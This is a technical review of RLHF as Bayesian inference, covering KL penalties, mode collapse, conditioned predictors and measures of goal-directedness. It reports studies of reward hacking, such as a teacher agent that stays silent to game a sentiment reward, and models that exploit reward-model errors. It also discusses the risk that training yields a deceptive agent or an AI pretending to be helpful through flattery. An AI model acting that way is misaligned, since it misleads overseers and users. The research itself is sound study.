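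Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Their argument, which they call a double dissociation, is that maximising reward without minimising divergence leads to collapse, while minimising divergence works without maximising reward. Their example of the second is Generative Distributional Control, which minimises KL(π*‖q), the divergence with its arguments reversed. This objective averages over texts from the target instead of the model, so it isn't equivalent to maximising a reward, yet the method gets results comparable with RLHF's. They conclude that divergence minimisation accounts for RLHF's success. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

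The point about generality is right, but the causal conclusion is weaker. By the identity above, maximising the penalised reward and minimising the divergence are the same thing, so no experiment on RLHF alone could show which of them explains its results. Comparison with other methods can help, but Generative Distributional Control also needs someone to specify which texts are good. Its success shows that a method can work without the reinforcement learning objective, but leaves open whether it can work without something like a reward.

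Korbak and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They take the reward model as given, although it is only a proxy for what people want and language models can learn to exploit its errors. The people who supply the comparisons often disagree. In two well-known RLHF projects, pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. The Bayesian view also gives little guidance on settings such as β. Korbak and colleagues say it doesn't yet explain why expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(q‖π0) throughout training in one set of experiments.

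The mathematics partly explains this last pattern. When β is large, the target's expected reward exceeds the base model's by about V/β, where V is the variance of the reward under the base model, and its divergence from the base model is about V/(2β²). The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence. This relationship is exact at every β if the base model's rewards follow a bell curve. But it describes the target distributions for different values of β, and a model in training need not pass through them.

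### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

According to Korbak and colleagues, the KL penalty explains how RLHF can preserve the base model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes a stronger version of this claim. It states in a corollary that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution", because the target assigns a probability above zero to every text the base model could produce.

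But a probability above zero can still be negligible. At β = 0.1 in the table above, the target gives text C 99.99% of the probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show how general this problem is by comparing any two texts under the target:

log[ π*(x)/π*(y) ] = log[ π0(x)/π0(y) ] + ( r(x) − r(y) )/β

If the base model assigns two texts equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target distribution at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward text about 10⁴³ times more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this value of β as commonly used. A model trained to match this target perfectly would therefore still be collapsed.

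If the two rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the odds are the same as the base model's at every β. Changing β therefore never makes a correct answer that the base model rarely gives more likely relative to an equally correct answer that it gives often. When the rarer text has the higher reward, the two are equally likely at one value of β, and the rarer text is more likely at any lower value. In the three-text example, B and C are equally likely at β = 1/log 3, or about 0.91.

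GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values, all runs but one ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most of them gave 1, which the base model was already more likely to output.

This experiment shows that KL-penalised training can collapse, but the target doesn't fully explain the result, so something in the training process must have contributed. With equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2. Unless those odds were already extreme, complete collapse is more extreme than the target, and a run that settles on 2 conflicts with it.

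Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer a plausible explanation for mode collapse in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They find that, under gradient ascent on expected reward, the push towards each outcome is its probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and wrong answers make up the rest. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1, but the pushes are 0.06 and 0.03, so the more common answer pulls further ahead. A KL penalty opposes this drift, but only in proportion to β. Sinha and colleagues counter it by dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome, which makes the ideal probabilities proportional to the rewards.

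GX-Chen and colleagues also change the rewards. For every text above a quality threshold, they replace the reward with

r(z) + β·( log π0(z) − log π0(x) )

where z is the good text that the base model finds most likely. The correction cancels the prior among good texts, so the target makes all of them equally probable. With this change, many runs of the 1-or-2 task gave both answers about equally often. In a creative writing and conversation task, it produced more distinct answers than two standard algorithms and higher scores from a reward model not used in training. These results support Korbak and colleagues' advice to think about the target first, even though they count against the idea that the usual target is diverse.

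### When the model can't represent the target

Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the rewards now commonly used to train models to reason, in which an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Models trained this way often become more accurate on a single attempt but solve fewer problems when given many attempts, sometimes fewer than the base model.

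With such rewards, expected reward alone doesn't distinguish between a model that always gives the same correct answer and one that gives every correct answer in turn. The KL penalty does. Let A be the share of the base model's answers that are correct. Under the target, the share is

μ = A·exp(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A·exp(1/β) )

As β goes to zero, μ goes to 1 and the target approaches the base model conditioned on correctness, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Sampling from the base model and discarding wrong answers produces this distribution. Among distributions that give only correct answers, it has the smallest divergence from the base model, −log A. The Bayesian reading is most literal in this limit, because the evidence is an actual event, namely that the answer is correct.

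The formula also makes β easier to interpret. A developer who wants 90% correct answers needs a β of 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and 0.46 if it is right half the time. If the base model is already right 90% of the time, β should be infinite, which leaves the model unchanged.

All of this assumes that the model can represent the target. To see what happens otherwise, compare two candidate models, q and q′:

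J(q′) − J(q) = [ μ(q′) − μ(q) ] − β·[ KL(q′‖π0) − KL(q‖π0) ]

At β = 0.1, a gain of ten percentage points in correctness offsets one extra nat of divergence from the base model. A network can easily learn to repeat a few correct answers, but spreading its probability over all the correct answers in the right proportions is much harder, and for some checkers provably impossible. Dymetman therefore expects a small β to push training towards a few memorised answers, but presents this as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem.

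To illustrate it, Dymetman used sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. There are 27 of these, few enough to compute everything exactly. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine correct sequences, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained model is a bigram model, in which each token can depend only on the one before it. It can't remember the first token when choosing the third, so it can't represent the filtered model. Starting from the base model, gradient ascent on J gave these results:

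| β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The base model's entropy is about 3.1 and the filtered model's is about 2.0. Dymetman also measured the total variation distance from the filtered model, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of sequences. This distance settled near 0.67 at small β, although a bigram model can achieve about 0.37.

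However, the closer alternatives are much less accurate. The bigram model that minimises the divergence in the opposite order, from the filtered model to the bigram model, is correct only 39% of the time, hardly better than the base model. The KL-penalised model lost variety but became almost always correct.

Misspecification also explains only part of the collapse. A bigram model that is always correct can produce at most three different sequences, because the middle token must determine both of its neighbours. But it can produce all of 000, 111 and 222, in the base model's proportions. Such a model would be about 0.49 from the filtered model, and by Dymetman's formula it has a higher J than one that always produces 000. The further collapse from three sequences to one must therefore be a failure of gradient ascent. Dymetman found that a model that could represent the target also collapsed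 at small β, and that starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the problem.

Researchers disagree about how much the order of the KL divergence contributes to mode collapse. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that minimising KL(q‖π*) causes collapse because it lets the model ignore good answers, whereas KL(π*‖q) heavily penalises leaving any out. Their alternative scored 43.9% on a set of hard optimisation puzzles, against 40.1% for GRPO, a standard algorithm for training models to reason. But their method uses squared error to match probabilities within small groups of sampled answers, and its target leaves out the base model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's order.

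GX-Chen and colleagues argue that β and the scale of the rewards matter more than the order of the KL divergence. The two positions can be reconciled. If the model can represent the target, both orders have the same minimum, so only the shape of the target matters, and that depends on β and the scale of the rewards. If the model can't represent the target, the two orders can lead to very different models, as in Dymetman's example.

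### Training that departs from the objective

The Bayesian reading also assumes that the software optimises J. Tang and Munos (2025) found in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that several popular implementations don't. Developers estimate the KL penalty from samples and differentiate the estimate. Depending on the estimator, the resulting gradient either averages to zero or follows the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, which leads to a different optimum. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four set-ups in *A Comedy of Estimators* and found that only one gives the correct gradient on average. It trained stably and led to better models. The set-up used in GRPO is biased but was also stable, while the other two could make training unstable or cause it to collapse.

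Some developers of reasoning models leave out the KL term because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. β is then zero, and the objective has no unique target when several answers are correct. The base model still matters as the starting point of training, but it no longer appears in the objective as a prior, so Korbak and colleagues' equivalence doesn't cover this kind of training as it stands.

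## What does this view say about whether a system has goals?

A language model at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective can be described equally well as a predictor that has updated on some evidence or as a decision-maker that pursues reward under a penalty for diverging from the original model. Alignment researchers who have discussed Korbak and colleagues' argument disagree about whether developers should want a predictor or a decision-maker.

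Some people want the model to be a decision-maker. They point out that the best action is not random, so a competent model should pick the output that looks best. If a user needs ten different answers, the reward can be designed to encourage diversity, for instance by rewarding whatever would solve the problem if all the earlier attempts had failed. On this view, closeness to web text has no value of its own, and the KL penalty is useful mainly because it stops the model from changing faster than the reward model can keep up.

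Others want a conditioned predictor because they doubt that people will ever give reliable feedback on something as hard as telling the truth. Optimising a model strongly against bad feedback teaches it to exploit that feedback, and they hope that staying close to human text will limit the damage.

This is partly a difference of purpose. Finding the shortest route through a maze takes only one path, but a weather forecast needs probabilities. The argument that predictors are safe also depends on whether RLHF produces a predictor, and on whether staying close to the base model restrains the resulting system.

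### What the model is conditioned on

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the claim that RLHF produces a predictive model with some condition applied, rather than an agent that optimises for reward. The paper calls this plausible but uncertain. If the hypothesis is true, developers can look for a safe condition, such as text by a careful human researcher, and design the reward to select it. If RLHF instead produces an agent, that agent will pursue its own objective whatever condition the developers intended, and may deceive them.

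The view that RLHF conditions a predictive model could be false in two ways. A model that predicts people needs some machinery for planning, because people plan, and training for helpfulness might start with a prediction of a helpful agent and then discard everything except that agent's planning. Alternatively, the right condition might take so much information to store in the network that an agent with a simple goal, which works out what earns reward, is the simpler solution.

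The equivalence with Bayesian inference can't determine whether a system is a predictor or an agent, because it concerns the probabilities of texts. A predictor and an agent could give the same probabilities on every training prompt and then behave differently on new ones.

Suppose the hypothesis is true anyway. One reward still fits many conditions. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a reward for helpfulness, which could select "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The target distribution lets us work out what happens to the odds. If the base model treats a text as coming from one of two kinds of author, z₁ or z₂, then

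π*(z₁)/π*(z₂) = [ π0(z₁)/π0(z₂) ] · E[exp(r/β) | z₁] / E[exp(r/β) | z₂]

If the two authors earn the same rewards, the last ratio is 1 and training doesn't change the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the sincere author over the pretender in the base model stay 9 to 1 after training, at any β. But if the pretender's texts always score 0.1 higher, perhaps because raters enjoy flattery, the odds drop to about 1.2 to 1 at β = 0.05.

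In *Interactions with other approaches*, a chapter of the same work, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how probable it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. The condition is then a definite event, which makes the evidence easier to interpret but doesn't help distinguish two authors whose texts get the same ratings.

The calculation also needs a KL penalty, which some developers leave out. The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* presents a run without the penalty (β = 0) as healthy. In that run, the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty, but they don't think the formal result applies to early stopping.

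### Staying close to an imitation

The base model is only an imitation of the people who wrote its training data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can stay close to the base model while behaving as none of those people would.

A single choice shows the problem. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the base model is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of 1%. The divergence from the person to the base model, which pretraining keeps small, is only 0.01 nats. For an agent that always takes the action, the divergence to the base model is log 100, or 4.6 nats, while the divergence to the person is infinite.

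Cohen and colleagues' argument about capable agents has four steps:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator must leave some probability on actions that the person would never take, because it lacks the data to exclude them.
2. An agent trained for reward can find those actions and build its behaviour on them.
3. Policies that earn nearly maximal reward have short descriptions.
4. An imitator that prefers simple explanations will be especially reluctant to exclude behaviour with a short description.

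They prove a theorem along these lines for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that gives every computable hypothesis a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of its program in bits. For any hypothesis about how people act, there is another that makes the same predictions until some simple event first happens, and from then on predicts near-optimal pursuit of reward. If describing the switch takes Δ more bits, the second hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, and no data from before the event can change that ratio. An agent that makes the switch therefore incurs a penalty of about Δ bits (0.69Δ nats) only once, however long it acts afterwards.

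More training data barely helps. As the data grows, simple events that have never happened before become harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

None of this contradicts Korbak and colleagues' equivalence. A model could match its target distribution perfectly and still do something that no human would, because the prior gave that behavior some probability.

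To see whether real models behave like this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the base model for the teacher. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a separate sentiment model, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the base model, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and continued silence added little. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it learned the same behavior less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's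 teaching to that of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student's remarks with repeated silence, so they infer that the agent was further from people than from the base model. This is a reasonable guess about human data. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test step 3, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The silence may instead have continued because language models tend to continue any repetitive pattern, which would be a flaw in the imitator rather than the open-mindedness that the theorem is about. Both explanations have much the same consequence for a developer who relies on the KL penalty.

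When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations in their experiment longer without raising the total divergence budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a model is behaving normally.

Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps all the hypotheses about how a trusted person acts that remain reasonably probable, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives actions X and Y probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and another gives them 0 and 1, the imitator gives X a probability of 0 and Y 0.7. It asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. As long as the true description of the trusted person is among the hypotheses, an agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person.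 Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it could limit superhuman performance.

### Goals as expectations

Control as inference keeps the goal outside the model of the world and introduces it as evidence of success. Active inference, a neuroscience theory associated mainly with Karl Friston, puts the goal into the model itself. The agent's prior assigns high probability to the observations it prefers, and the agent acts to bring them about. For instance, someone who is cold predicts feeling warm and puts on a coat to make the prediction correct.

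Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, wrote the two theories in the same notation. Suppose the agent can't see the state s directly and gets an observation o instead. For a fixed plan, the quantity to minimise at each time step is

Control as inference: −E[ r(s, a) ] − E[ log p(o | s) ]

Active inference: −E[ log p̃(o) ] − E[ KL( q(s | o) ‖ q(s) ) ]

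Here p̃ is the prior over preferred observations, and q holds the agent's predictions under the plan. The second line is the expected free energy. The terms compare as follows:

| Term | Control as inference | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Reward, as the log-probability of success | Log-probability of the observation under the preference prior |
| Changing the dynamics | Zero if the true dynamics are held fixed | Absent |
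| Ambiguity of observations | Favours states that are easy to identify | Absent |
| Information gain | Absent | Favours observations that change beliefs about the state |
| Departing from the prior over actions | Present when inferring a policy | The same |

The value terms match if log p̃(o) equals the reward up to a constant, so the important difference is information gain. If food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes and a label shows which, reading the label is worth log 2, or 0.69 nats, in active inference, even before the agent uses the answer. Millidge and colleagues conclude that active inference leads naturally to directed exploration, whereas control as inference offers only random exploration, a weakness that O'Donoghue and colleagues had also criticised.

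When the agent can see the state, the information term also counts observing the outcome of a gamble as information, and the expected free energy reduces to KL(q(o)‖p̃(o)). The agent then treats its preferences as frequencies to match. Suppose p̃ gives food a probability of 0.8 and no food 0.2. A plan that always gets food scores 0.22 and one that gets food 80% of the time scores 0, where lower is better, so the agent chooses the plan that leaves it without food 20% of the time. Control as inference, with log p̃ as the reward, scores the same plans at 0.22 and 0.50 and chooses the reliable one. If p̃ gives food a probability of 0.999, active inference also prefers the reliable plan, by 0.001 to 0.88. An active inference agent therefore behaves like a reward maximiser in this example only when its preferences are sharp enough.

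Some versions of active inference are equivalent to control as inference. Millidge and colleagues show that moving the preferences from the prior over observations to the likelihood removes the information-gain term and gives Levine's objective for a fully observed problem. Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, treat past measurements and desired future observations as one series of data. Fitting the past measurements estimates the state, and fitting the desired observations chooses the controls. In a simple linear example, this recovers the standard optimal controller. Their objective also has no separate information-gain term, so the result is consistent with Millidge and colleagues' comparison.

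Imohiosen and colleagues also report that critics find active inference opaque and hard to distinguish from optimal control. They add that, as of 2020, it had not produced control algorithms competitive with the best alternatives. Active inference is distinctive as a theory of agency because it places an agent's goals among its predictions. But if an agent with goals in its predictions can have the same objective as an agent with a separate reward, we can't tell from behaviour alone which kind we are looking at.

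### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, set aside the question of where a goal is stored. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. To turn this into a number, they need to know what behaviour a goal predicts, and they use the maximum entropy policies of Levine's corrected method. For a utility function U, their measure is

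MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n) ) ]

where π is the system's actual policy, π_β is the soft-optimal policy for U at temperature β, and n is the number of available actions. The measure is the number of nats by which the hypothesis "this system is pursuing U, with some level of competence" predicts actions better than a random guess. The best β is the one at which π_β earns the same expected utility as the real system.

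In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy does the same. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices under that policy is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure allows negative temperatures, which means reliable failure also counts as evidence of a goal.

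Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. When the utility function is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one that fits best.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world, where an agent has to walk past a cliff in a wind that sometimes blows it towards the edge. Scores fell towards zero as they made the agent's actions more random. In another test they enlarged the goal area, and the score for the true reward fell even though the agent still acted optimally, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a utility that rewarded only those squares fitted its behaviour well. These results are sensible, but they come from one toy environment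 with policies whose goals the researchers already knew.

The measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the class of utilities is rich enough, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be uninformative. Leaving out the variable that a system is actually optimizing makes the score too low. The score also covers only the situations that the system encounters, so two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different ones and get very different scores.

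Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not being hungry. Each extra detail gives a different goal, but these goals often produce the same behaviour. They also add a second mouse, whose choices depend on what the first one will do, and argue that the calculation then quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that a goal-directedness score only describes how well a formal model fits a system.

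The objection about detail is a good one, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. But the score isn't arbitrary, because two researchers who agree on the variables and the utilities will get the same number. MacDermott and colleagues present the score as the evidence for goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides.

Low scores can also reflect a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) therefore measures how fully a model uses its abilities when a larger task calls for them. It found that most models do not use them fully.

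### Fitting a goal and representing one

The mathematics of RLHF has the same problem as scoring a model on its own text. Take any model π that gives a positive probability to the same texts as the base model, and define a reward

r(x) = β · log[ π(x) / π0(x) ]

Putting this reward into the formula for the target distribution gives back π exactly. Every such model, even one damaged at random, is therefore a perfect Bayesian update of the base model for some reward. The description is informative only if we specified the reward beforehand, or if it is simple enough that we can use it to predict what the model does in new situations.

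Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, distinguish two ways of reading models like these. On an "as if" reading, the inference is a tool for finding a distribution that describes the agent's behaviour. On a process reading, the steps of the calculation are meant to be the agent's own reasoning steps. Korbak and colleagues' equivalence and MacDermott and colleagues' measure both support the "as if" reading, but a process reading needs evidence from inside the system.

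*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such evidence in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a maze and was asked to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When the goal was behind a locked door, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time.

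When the door was removed, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether this reflects a weak goal of collecting keys or a mistaken belief that the key would be needed.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers that extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, even where the map was inaccurate. After the model had reasoned in text, its activity encoded less information about the layout and more about the next move.

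This is better evidence of a represented goal than any behavioural score, although a probe can find information that a network holds but doesn't use. The task was also favourable, because the prompt stated the goal and the researchers knew what to look for. To find a goal that a model had picked up in training, they would have to guess the goal before they could train a probe for it.
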